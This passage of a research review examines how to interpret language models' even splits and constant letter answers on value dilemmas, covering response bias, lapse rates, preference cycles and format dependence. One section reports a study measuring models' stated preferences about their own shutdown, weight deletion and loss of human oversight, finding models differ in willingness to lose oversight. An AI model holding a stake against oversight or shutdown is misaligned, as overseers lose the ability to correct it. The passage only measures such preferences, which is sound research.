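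DeepSeek's result is the hardest to explain under the indifference view. The model would have to have found the options equal, or nearly so, in all 18 dilemmas, from candour against care to tradition against innovation. That is possible, but the other eight models each followed the content on at least seven dilemmas, and DeepSeek's model chose much more firmly once it was allowed to reason. Reasoning might have created those preferences instead of revealing them, so even this result does not disprove the indifference view.

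For Opus and Sonnet, Won and colleagues' results do not rebut the objection. Both interpretations predict the correlation, because it follows from the definitions. Both also predict low scores on the locked dilemmas and higher scores elsewhere. The direction flips show that models have leanings on other dilemmas, but they are not evidence about the locked ones, which rarely get far enough from 0.50 to count. Sonnet's nine locked dilemmas are not clearly more than a respondent tossing a coin would show.

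The narrower claim holds despite the objection. Even if every one of Opus's locks were a tie, an index of 0.34 would not have shown this, and a researcher would still need to report the number of locked dilemmas beside it. Whether those dilemmas were ties depends on how Opus would have answered if one side had been stronger. The results of the nine-model comparison don't show this, because the options in each dilemma never changed.

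## The view that a stance and a response bias act together

The two views so far treat a constant letter as a sign of one condition, either a tie or a failed measurement. For Huang, a stance and a response bias can both affect the same answer, which depends on their sum. In the leave example, a leaning toward mercy and a pull toward B reinforce each other when mercy is option B and oppose each other when it is option A. If the pull is stronger, the model usually answers B in both orders, and its most frequent letter doesn't reveal the leaning.

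On this view, a model's answers often reflect both a stance and a response bias, so researchers should measure how strong each is rather than ask whether the model is torn or not reading. Huang's study, released in July 2026 and revised in November, attempts this with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Several ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million draws. The twenty dilemmas come from research on human moral judgment and cover subjects such as tyrannicide, assisted suicide and ransom. In each, weighing the consequences favours one action and a moral rule favours the other.

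### Estimating the stance from ratings

To estimate a stance without a binary question, Huang has the model rate each course of action separately. In one prompt it rates how morally acceptable the first course is, from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). In another it rates the alternative. The stance, written θ, is the difference between the two ratings as a share of the scale, averaged over several versions of the question:

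θ = average of (rating of course 1 − rating of course 2) / length of the scale

If a model rates approving the leave at 7 and turning it down at 4, θ is 0.3 in favour of approving. Equal ratings give 0, and θ ranges from −1 to +1.

Each dilemma has 24 rating prompts. They combine the two courses with three wordings (whether the course is acceptable, is right or should happen), two scale lengths and two directions, so a high number means approval in only half of the prompts. Subtracting the ratings cancels a tendency to give everything a high number, similar to the bias Meyer and colleagues found in personality tests. It doesn't cancel a tendency to choose numbers near the middle of the scale, which would make every stance look weaker than it is.

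The ratings were fairly stable across these versions. For a given dilemma, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the configuration, while across dilemmas it spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 units available. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation within a dilemma came from differences between prompts and 10% from repeating the same prompt. Varying the prompt therefore improves the estimate much more than repeating it.

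### Opposite questions

Huang then asks two yes-or-no questions about the first course of action, identical except that one uses "APPROVE" and the other "OPPOSE". A respondent with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other.

Let p+ be the share of draws that favour course 1 when "yes" favours it (the approve form). Let p− be the share that favour course 1 when "no" favours it (the oppose form). Then

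- stance: z = p+ + p− − 1
- bias: b = p+ − p−

A model that favours course 1 on every draw has p+ = p− = 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that always answers "no" has p+ = 0 and p− = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1. A model that answers as if by tossing a fair coin has p+ = p− = 0.5, so z and b are both 0.

The first quantity equals twice the averaged choice rate minus 1, and its absolute value is the score that Won and colleagues' concentration index gives to a single dilemma. The second is the information that averaging discards.

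With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average b of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", meaning that it answered "no" on about 95% of draws, averaged over the approve and oppose forms. Yet its answers still depended on the content. Across the dilemmas, z from the yes/no questions and θ from the ratings had a correlation of 0.81. Answers unrelated to the options would produce such a correlation only by chance.

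### Separating the word, the place, the label and the verdict

In these prompts, "no" is a particular word, the second option and a negative verdict. Any of these features could make the model more likely to answer "no", and b alone doesn't show which one does. Huang crosses the features, using every combination of them, to separate their effects.

The first crossing reverses the order of the two words. If b₁ is the bias when "yes" comes first and b₂ the bias when "no" comes first, then

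- word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2
- place = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

A pull toward the word "no" makes both b₁ and b₂ negative, whereas a pull toward whichever word comes second changes sign when the word order is reversed. For Sonnet 4.5, b₁ was −0.91 and b₂ works out to about −0.48, so the pull toward "no" accounts for −0.70 of b₁ and the pull toward the second word for −0.21.

The word component still mixes a pull toward the word "no" with a pull toward the negative verdict it expresses. The second crossing separates them by replacing the words with neutral labels. Half of the prompts use A for yes and B for no, and the other half reverse this. Each labeling is combined with both wordings of the question (approve or oppose) and both answer orders, which makes eight versions of each question. Different averages over these versions give the pull toward a letter, toward a position in the answer order, and toward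 whichever letter stands for "yes", which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

| Configuration | b, "yes" first | Word | Place | Letter | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
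| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

The first three columns of numbers come from the yes/no prompts, and the last two come from the prompts with lettered options. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no", the option in second place, or B. A positive verdict attachment means a pull toward the affirmative answer.

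The second crossing can separate a bias toward the letter B from a bias toward the second position. In the lettered prompts, Opus 5 had a bias of −0.32 toward B and a slight bias of +0.09 toward whichever answer came first. With the digits 1 and 2 as labels, its label bias was only +0.01. A label bias may therefore disappear when a researcher changes the labels, and its absence with one pair of labels doesn't rule it out with another.

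Luna, a model from OpenAI, has the opposite profile to Sonnet 4.5. Its b is small (−0.08), but in the lettered prompts it chose the affirmative answer on about 71% of draws, averaged over approve and oppose, where a consistent respondent would average 50%. The result was similar with digits (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). Swapping letters or reversing their order cannot remove this bias, because Luna favors the meaning "yes" rather than any particular symbol.

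But this result depends on how the questions are worded. Huang repeated the test with pairs of complete questions about opposite actions. In the leave example, the pair might be "Should the request be approved?" and "Should the request be turned down?" Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell to +0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Much of the original effect may therefore be a reaction to the words "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general readiness to agree.

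It is also unclear whether the same pull was present in the plain yes/no prompts. If it was, a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" would have had to cancel it almost exactly. In Huang's closest test, which used "I do" and "I do not" as labels, Luna instead leaned toward "I do", at +0.29.

### Why the bias shows most near a tie

These averages partly depend on the choice of dilemmas. If a model has strong views on every item in a test, its answers will follow the content even if it also has a considerable response bias. Huang therefore fits a curve that relates the yes/no answers to the stance from the ratings:

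p± = σ( (θ ± m) / s )

The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability and equals 0.50 at zero. The parameter *m* is the response bias in the same units as the stance, added in one form of the question and subtracted in the other. The parameter *s* measures decisiveness, and the smaller it is, the more abruptly the answers switch when the combined stance and bias crosses zero. It reflects more than the sampling temperature, since its fitted values ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every configuration ran at a temperature of 1.

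Suppose *m* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1. With a weak stance of 0.1, the first form gives (0.1 + 0.4) / 0.1 = 5, and σ(5) is 0.99. The second form gives (0.1 − 0.4) / 0.1 = −3, and σ(−3) is 0.05. The table repeats the calculation for other stances with the same bias.

| Stance θ | p+ | p− | Averaged choice rate | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
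| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

At a stance of 0.1, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and looks locked, while at 0.8 it seems to have no bias.

Under the formula, a lock (the same most frequent answer in both forms) occurs whenever the stance is smaller than the bias, regardless of *s*. Exact ties meet this condition, as do weak leanings and, when the bias is large, moderate ones. A lock therefore shows that the stance is smaller than the bias, not that it is zero.

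Averaging preserves the direction of a weak stance if the formula is right, but detecting it takes many draws. In the second row of the table, the averaged rate is only 0.02 above an even split. A researcher would need about 120 draws in each form to get the 95% margin of error that small, whereas Won and colleagues took 20 in each order.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that such hidden leanings are common. With reasoning off, its fitted pull toward "no" was 0.42 and its *s* was 0.375, and the curve accounted for 70% of the variation in its answers. On seven of 18 dilemmas, the model's own ratings gave a stance weaker than 0.42, so the curve predicts mostly "no" to both questions. None of the seven was an exact tie, since the weakest stance was 0.19, a gap of about two points on a ten-point scale.

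Results from Sonnet 4.5 support the same point without a fitted curve. On seven of the 18 dilemmas, the model's ratings of the two courses differed by at least half the scale. Its average b over all 18 was −0.91, so at most three dilemmas can have had a bias weaker than −0.5. On at least four of the seven, then, the model mostly answered "no" to both questions when "yes" came first. These cases are hard to explain as ties, which counts against the indifference view as a general account of constant answers.

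The curve also shows that a bias near zero can have several explanations. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a fitted word bias of −0.03, and by Huang's criterion 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it, so a large bias should have been visible. Only three were close for Gemini 3 Flash. Its average bias was small, but according to the fit, this was because its strong stances left little room for two opposing biases to show. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data provide little evidence about its susceptibility.

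Huang also tested whether the curve could predict the average biases on ten new dilemmas. Huang made the predictions from Haiku's fitted parameters and its ratings of the new dilemmas, before decoding any of the yes/no answers.

| Bias | Average on the original dilemmas | Prediction for the new ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Place | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close, but the old average would have been closer for place. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for place. The averages were close partly because errors on different dilemmas cancelled out. All ten new dilemmas were near a tie for Haiku, so the test could not show whether the bias weakens as the stance gets stronger.

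### What a lapse rate catches

A respondent may also sometimes answer at random, without favouring any option, word or letter, and neither a stance nor a response bias accounts for such answers. Researchers who study perception call these *lapses* and attribute them to causes such as a loss of concentration. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* describes a common approach, which treats each choice as coming either from a process that depends on what the person saw or from one that doesn't.

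Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. For a choice between two options, their rule amounts to

P(x) = (1 − ε) × q + ε / 2

Here *q* is the probability that the model chooses x when it answers from its preferences, and it follows a logistic curve like Huang's. The lapse rate, ε, is the share of answers given at random. If ε is 0.2, even a model with an overwhelming preference chooses its favourite only 90% of the time.

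The next table compares three habits, each with *s* at 0.1. The first is Huang's additive bias with *m* at 0.4. The second is a lapse rate of 20%. The third is answering "yes" on 20% of draws regardless of the question, just as the model in the earlier calculation answered A on a fixed share of draws.

| Habit | Stance 0.1: p+ and p− | Stance 0.8: p+ and p− |
|---|---|---|
| Additive bias toward "yes" | 0.99 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
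| Random answers on 20% of draws | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| "Yes" on 20% of draws | 0.78 and 0.58 | 1.00 and 0.80 |

Random answers leave b at zero, so a test for letter bias will not find them. Instead, they limit how high the choice rate can go, however strong the stance. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes this as a vertical compression of the response curve. Lapses are therefore easiest to see on easy questions, and an additive bias on close ones. The third habit gives a b of 0.20 at both stances. Huang found that b was large near a tie and shrank on dilemmas where a model was decided, which fits an additive bias better than a fixed share of automatic answers.

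One formula can include both kinds of error. *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task*, a 2026 experiment, fits a response bias together with separate lapse rates for stimuli on the left and on the right. Neither study of language models includes both. Huang's curve has no lapse rate, so random answers would tend to increase *s* and make the model look less decisive. Abels and colleagues include a tendency to repeat the previous action in repeated games, but their rule has no term for the label or place of an option. Under that rule, a model that always answered A when the options were in random order would look like one that answered at random.

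Biases can also look like lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that pooling choices made under different biases can produce a curve that seems to contain random errors, even though none of the choices was random. Order averaging could have the same effect, because it pools two curves that the bias has shifted in opposite directions. In the earlier table, a stance of 0.5 gave an averaged choice rate of 0.87. Someone who saw only that rate might infer a firm preference with random answers on about a quarter of the draws.

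To estimate a lapse rate properly, a researcher needs questions on which the model's preference is overwhelming. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the stimulus became, because mistakes on a test's easiest items may just mean that those items were not easy enough. Sets of value dilemmas rarely include such questions, since the people who write them usually want both options to be defensible.

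### What the estimates assume

Huang's calculations treat "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites, but someone neutral about a proposal could truthfully answer "no" to both. That would produce a negative b without any response bias. The lettered prompts are evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5. A neutral respondent should have kept choosing the letter that stood for "no", but the model's verdict attachment was close to zero. When Huang let models answer in their own words, they also nearly always committed to one course. GPT-5.4 mini, which was near a tie on almost every dilemma, had a word component of only +0.01 in the yes/no prompts, so being close to neutral does not by itself lead a model to answer "no" twice.

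The evidence from the lettered prompts is thin, however, because Sonnet 4.5's result comes from 11 dilemmas. No comparison in the main analysis uses more than 18, since Huang left out two dilemmas about a vet that some models refused to answer. With so few dilemmas, the 95% intervals are too narrow, and in Huang's simulations they contained the true value about 90% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also gave many replies that Huang's program could not read as a yes or no, so its b of −0.91 comes from the 43% of matched sets of prompts in which every reply was readable.

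Using the curve also means assuming that the bias is equally strong in both forms and that equal ratings mean an even choice once the bias is removed. The second assumption could be wrong, because a model might rate two courses as equally acceptable and still prefer to carry out one of them. Every estimate of θ would then be off by some amount, and a stance of 0.1 might be a tie. This objection applies less to the larger stances behind Sonnet 4.5's repeated "no" than to the weaker ones inferred for Haiku.

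A measured bias may also change over time, so estimates of *m* from one month may not be suitable for correcting answers from another. Huang compared matched prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same model name and with reasoning off. A measure of the order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the contrast between approve and oppose stayed at −0.27.

Most of these results concern yes/no questions about a single course of action, whereas Won and colleagues had models choose between two labelled options. Huang's account could plausibly explain their letter locks, but the fitted biases do not carry over directly. A researcher could apply the account to the 11 dilemmas on which Opus 4.8 was locked by having the model rate both options in each one. Clearly unequal ratings would suggest that the model leaned toward one option but its bias toward a letter hid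 this, while equal ratings would be consistent with a tie.

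## The view that there is no single preference to be undecided about

On the three views described so far, a model has at most one leaning on each question, though that leaning may be zero or hidden by a response bias. Chawla and colleagues allow for a model to have several firm orderings of the options, so an even split in its answers can mean that opposing orderings came up about equally often. Political scientists had a similar dispute about people decades earlier, after noticing how often voters contradicted themselves from one interview to the next.

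### Voters who changed their answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

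The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If these people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, because opinions would have had less time to change. Converse concluded that the public consisted mostly of people with fixed opinions and people with no opinion who answered more or less at random.

Converse tested this "black and white" model on a statement that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belonged to the random group, so their answers in 1958 and 1960 should have had a correlation of zero. Those who had not switched were a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who had repeated an answer by luck, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual figures were 0.004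 and 0.49. The model fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on power and housing.

In a footnote, Converse considered whether the people who seemed to answer at random might instead each be torn exactly 50-50. He suggested testing this by making the statement slightly easier or harder to agree with, which should move a torn person to one side but leave a person with no opinion answering at random. He had no such data, but he thought it absurd that these people were torn, because that required one group with firm views, another in "perfect and exquisite conflict", and hardly anyone in between.

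Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people are somewhere between having a fixed opinion and having none. They assumed that people hold reasons for both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, a few of these reasons come to mind, partly by chance and partly because something has recently brought them up. The person then answers by averaging them.

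Their evidence includes a 1987 survey that asked people to explain their thinking in two interviews a month apart. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Another respondent gave similar reasons for and against government job guarantees in both interviews but switched sides, and the researchers suggest this person may have chosen at random. Across three issues, 73 to 96% of people whose reasons all pointed one way gave the same answer twice, compared with 50 to 63% of those whose reasons balanced exactly, although these balanced groups contained only 7 to 16 people.

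The conflict rarely showed within a single interview. How mixed a person's reasons were in one interview hardly predicted whether their answer would change, so someone could sound firm in both interviews and still reach opposite conclusions.

An earlier question should push people's answers in a consistent direction if they answer from whatever comes to mind, but not if they answer at random. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% were willing when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. This favours Zaller and Feldman's account, although a person with no opinion could also take a cue from the previous question.

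Converse's own test is less decisive than it looks. In a simplified version with two possible answers, suppose that every voter has an 80% chance of giving the answer they favor, that half of the voters favor each answer, and that each response is independent of the last. Then 68% would give the same answer in two interviews and 52% in all three. Now suppose instead that 36% of voters have fixed opinions, again evenly divided, and the other 64% toss a coin each time. The percentages would be the same. In both populations, the second and third answers would also have zero correlation among people who switched sides between the first two interviews. The results would differ only from a fourth interview on, when 41% of the first population and 44% of the second would have given four identical answers.

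Researchers can ask a model one question hundreds of times, but all the answers come from a single respondent and yield only one choice rate. As the earlier leave-request example showed, choosing at random and switching between two firm perspectives can produce the same rate. Chawla and colleagues therefore look at how a model's choices on many different pairs of options fit together.

### Cycles in a model's choices

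Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth task, from the Moral Machine study, they chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. Each model compared every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

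On the Moral Machine task, GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. This is an *intransitive cycle*, like the earlier one with the car, the horse and the kayak, and no ranking of the three people fits all three choices.

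Random variation around a single ranking does not explain the cycle. Suppose that each person has a fixed score for how readily the model sacrifices them, and that every comparison adds independent noise of the same kind to both scores. If the model picks the athlete over the executive in most draws, the athlete's score must be higher. If it picks the executive over the old woman in most draws, the executive's score must be higher than hers. The gap between the athlete and the old woman is then larger than either of the other two gaps, so the model should pick the athlete over her at least as reliably as it made the other two choices. In general, for three items i, j and k,

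if P(i over j) ≥ ½ and P(j over k) ≥ ½, then P(i over k) ≥ the larger of the two

If the first two rates were 60% and 70%, the third would have to be at least 70%, but in the cycle it is below 50%.

But the rule depends on equal noise. The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues use lets the noise differ between items, so it can break the rule even with only one ranking. For example, three outcomes might have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. The first would beat the second 84% of the time but beat the third, which ranks lower, only 75% of the time. The model still cannot produce a full cycle, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half of the draws. Chawla and colleagues' main statistic measures how far choices fall short of the rule on average. A large shortfall therefore counts against a single ranking with equal noise,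 but only clear cycles count against a single ranking whose noise can differ between items.

### Several orderings instead of one

Combining several rankings can produce a cycle even when none of them contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in the eighteenth century. In the invented example below, a model follows each of three rankings in a third of its draws.

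| Ordering | Most readily sacrificed | Next | Least readily sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Athlete | Executive | Old woman |
| 2 | Executive | Old woman | Athlete |
| 3 | Old woman | Athlete | Executive |

The athlete comes before the executive in orderings 1 and 3, so the model sacrifices the athlete rather than the executive two thirds of the time. By the same count, two thirds of the time it sacrifices the executive rather than the old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

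Chawla and colleagues fit a model of this kind, in which the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of draws that follow ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and σ is the logistic function from Huang's curve. The term αₖ is the share of choices made by a fair coin toss. The researchers include it because models' responses to difficult choices sometimes contain a statement that the pick is random. It works like the lapse rate in Abels and colleagues' rule.

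In this formula, an even split on one pair can come from equal scores, a high α, or opposing orderings. Only the results of the two items against the other 48 can help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers summarise the fit with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). It is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight, 2 if two orderings share it equally, and about 1.4 if they divide it 90 to 10. The fit allows at most five orderings.

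| Respondent | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
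| People (pooled answers) | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle properly, so its estimate is less reliable. Values close to 5 are also uncertain because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five.

Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the moral task. It tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. The largest group of human answers, 59%, follows a similar ordering. Another 26% favour sparing people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

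The factual tasks show that a model's several orderings can have a cause other than several systems of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B has about three orderings of American cities by population. It places Denver third in two of them and 41st in the one it follows most often. The researchers attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items. Similar confusion could also produce several orderings on a moral task, and the fit alone would not show which cause was responsible.

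The fit gives Gemma 4 31B only one ordering of the people in the Moral Machine, yet the model's choices on that task failed the test for a single ranking. Gemma 3 12B shows the same mismatch on the other three tasks. Something besides competing orderings must therefore cause at least part of the inconsistency.

One possible cause is that the model favours certain letters. In the published procedure, each pair gets two random letters, which stay with the same two items through both orders and all four wordings, so changing the order does not remove any advantage an item gets from its letter. Since the letters differ from pair to pair, these advantages could create cycles. The researchers mention that they could repeat their test with fixed labels, but they check only the wording and the order.

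The best argument for the mixture is that in most cases it predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The largest gains came on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. The researchers claim only to describe behaviour. They acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist.

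The view that a model has several preference orderings also does not explain letter locks, where the model picks the same letter whichever option it labels. An ordering selects an item, so the chosen letter should change when the labels are swapped, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers B almost every time. Several orderings more plausibly explain even splits in which the model gives both letters under each labelling.

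### When the question takes another form

Chawla and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions but always asked for a choice between two items. If a model has a single preference, its answers should also show that preference when the format changes. Hung (2026) tested this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, using eight models and 15 outcomes that concern the models themselves, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight.

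Hung measured each outcome with five question formats, called instruments, and repeated each measurement five times. One is the forced choice used by Mazeika and colleagues, and in another the model predicts its own forced choice. Two measure how large a downside the model accepts to earn points, and one of these expresses the downside in numbers while the other uses words. In the last, the model states directly how much of one outcome is worth how much of another.

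Some outcomes score higher with every model and instrument, which accounts for 17.9% of the variation in scores. Some instruments raise or lower particular outcomes for all models alike, which accounts for 29.7%. Scores also vary when the same measurement is repeated. The remaining variation comes from differences between models. Differences that appear whichever instrument Hung uses account for 2.7% of the total, and those that appear only with particular instruments account for 18.6%.

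Hung's main result, which compares these last two figures, is that 87.6% of the variation that distinguishes models depends on the instrument. In simulations without any instrument effect, sampling noise alone produced an average of 27.8%, and 95% of the results were below 36.5%.

The 87.6% result concerns claims that models differ, such as that one minds shutdown more than another. A preference that all the models share, and that every instrument detects, does not enter the calculation, so the result does not mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences are artefacts.

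Hung also estimates how well a model's profile across the 15 outcomes would hold up with a fresh set of instruments. The coefficient is 0.348, where 1 would mean perfect reproduction. For a single instrument used once, it is 0.051. Doubling the number of repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the number of instruments raises it to 0.516. More repeats, the usual remedy for noisy answers, therefore do little to make the profile reproducible with new instruments.

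Human oversight is an exception. Models differed in how willing they were to lose it, and these differences held across instruments, with a coefficient of 0.894. No other outcome reached 0.80, a common standard for measurements used to make decisions about individual cases. For four outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights, Hung found no differences between models that held across instruments.

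These estimates cover only five of the eight models. Hung excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 because the calculation needs a score for every combination of model, instrument and outcome, and all three had missing scores, some due to refusals. The instruments may also measure different things. Someone can prefer one outcome to another and still be unwilling to give up any points for it, so a mismatch between the two measures does not always mean that one is wrong.

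### Preferred outcomes as prizes

If a model's choices reflect broader values, those values might also affect how it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models. The researchers first used forced choices to estimate how each model ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won a competition.

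For each task, the model wrote one version for a prize near the top of its ranking and another for a prize near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the two versions without being told the prizes. The version written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit, and a larger gap between the two prizes made no difference.

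The models were able to write better. When the researchers instead added an instruction stressing the importance of doing well, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The prize could also affect quality, as work written for a clearly harmful prize won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated prize.

So a model can consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about. The test does not show that the preferences have no effect anywhere, because the sponsor was fictional and training that rewards good work regardless of the prize could produce this result. The paper cites a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

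The stated choices were orderly enough that a single ranking for each model predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs not used to fit the ranking. This is compatible with the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found, because the score counts only which option won, not how often. Three of the four sets of outcomes also combined a group with a number of lives saved, which probably made many comparisons easy.

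### A stable leaning within one format

Defenders of a single preference can reply that a model may have a stable leaning within one instrument even if its answers change across instruments. Hung's results support them. Averaged over the models, the ranking of outcomes from forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from self-predictions, and the rankings from the two instruments that offered points correlated at 0.86. But the forced-choice ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking from one of the point-based instruments (0.01) and a negative correlation with the other (−0.29).

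A model's answers can also agree across formats that look quite different. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings correlated strongly with its yes-or-no answers. Both formats asked about the same moral judgment, whereas Hung's study compared choices with prices. Huang's correlation also includes judgments that most models may share, which Hung's 87.6% figure excludes.

Critics of Converse defended voters in a similar way. Pierce and Rose reanalysed the same interviews in 1974 and argued that people whose answers vary over time may still have an attitude. Others blamed vague questions. Converse had already argued that the questions could not be the whole problem, because they produced much steadier answers from people with a strong interest in the issue. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, criticised both sides. He saw a continuum between having an attitude and having none, whereas Converse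 drew a sharp line. He also objected that Pierce and Rose had assumed a stable attitude behind the changing answers.

The same objection applies to models. A researcher has to show that a leaning exists within a format, for instance by finding that the model's choices predict its other choices of the same kind, and the result covers only that format. A model that chooses mercy in 90% of forced choices about the leave request will probably do so again when asked the same question, but it might still assign mercy a low value in another format or write a reply that turns the colleague down. An even split is limited in the same way, since a model that chooses fairness and mercy equally often may clearly favor one when it rates them separately.

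## Does the answer follow the content when the labels are swapped?

Researchers who counterbalance their questions already have the data for the first test of an even split. They only need to compare the letters the model gave in each option order before averaging the results. If the letter stays the same after the swap, the answer has not followed the content.

Won and colleagues call this a letter-invariance check. They count a dilemma as locked only if both orders have the same majority letter, so a dilemma with a 10–10 split in either order doesn't count. When they questioned Opus 4.8 through two other access configurations, they found locks on 39% and 22% of the dilemmas. Breaking ties toward a letter would have raised these figures to 44% and 28%.

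The rule for reading replies also matters. The first version extracted letters from refusals, which made one of Haiku's dilemmas look locked. Under the stricter rule, only 13 replies to that dilemma counted as choices, and it no longer looked locked.

### Why repetition cannot replace the swap

A model can give the same answer every time and still depend on the order of the options. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested a commercial model called JEV, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. JEV judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge about interest rates and, in a separate task, which showed more uncertainty about the US debt ceiling.

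When the researchers repeated 493 requests exactly, JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. When they reversed the order of the two answers, the winner changed in 8.8% of pairs in the first task and 8.5% in the second. Someone who only repeated the requests would have concluded that JEV's judgments hardly ever change.

An overall count of how often a model picks the first or second answer can also hide the effect of order. JEV picked the second answer slightly more often in the first task and showed almost no preference for either position in the second task, yet swapping the order changed about as many winners in both. Opposite preferences on different pairs can cancel out in the total, so researchers need to compare the two orders item by item.

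The gap between repeating and reordering also appears in models other than JEV. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), two earlier models compared medical answers three times in each order. About 4% of their judgments were inconsistent across repeats, while 17% changed with the order, even though the models were prompted to avoid position bias.

In *GYROval*, a habit of choosing the second option could look like strong secular and emancipative values, because the options were always in the same order. *GYROval* put 225 scenarios to 20 models at least 30 times each and scored how often a model chose the more secular or emancipative option. A rough automatic check could identify that option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would therefore score about 0.91 on those 141 scenarios, and more repeats would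 make the score look more reliable. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they no longer have its sample size or results. They plan to repeat part of the test in both orders.

### Repeats at temperature zero

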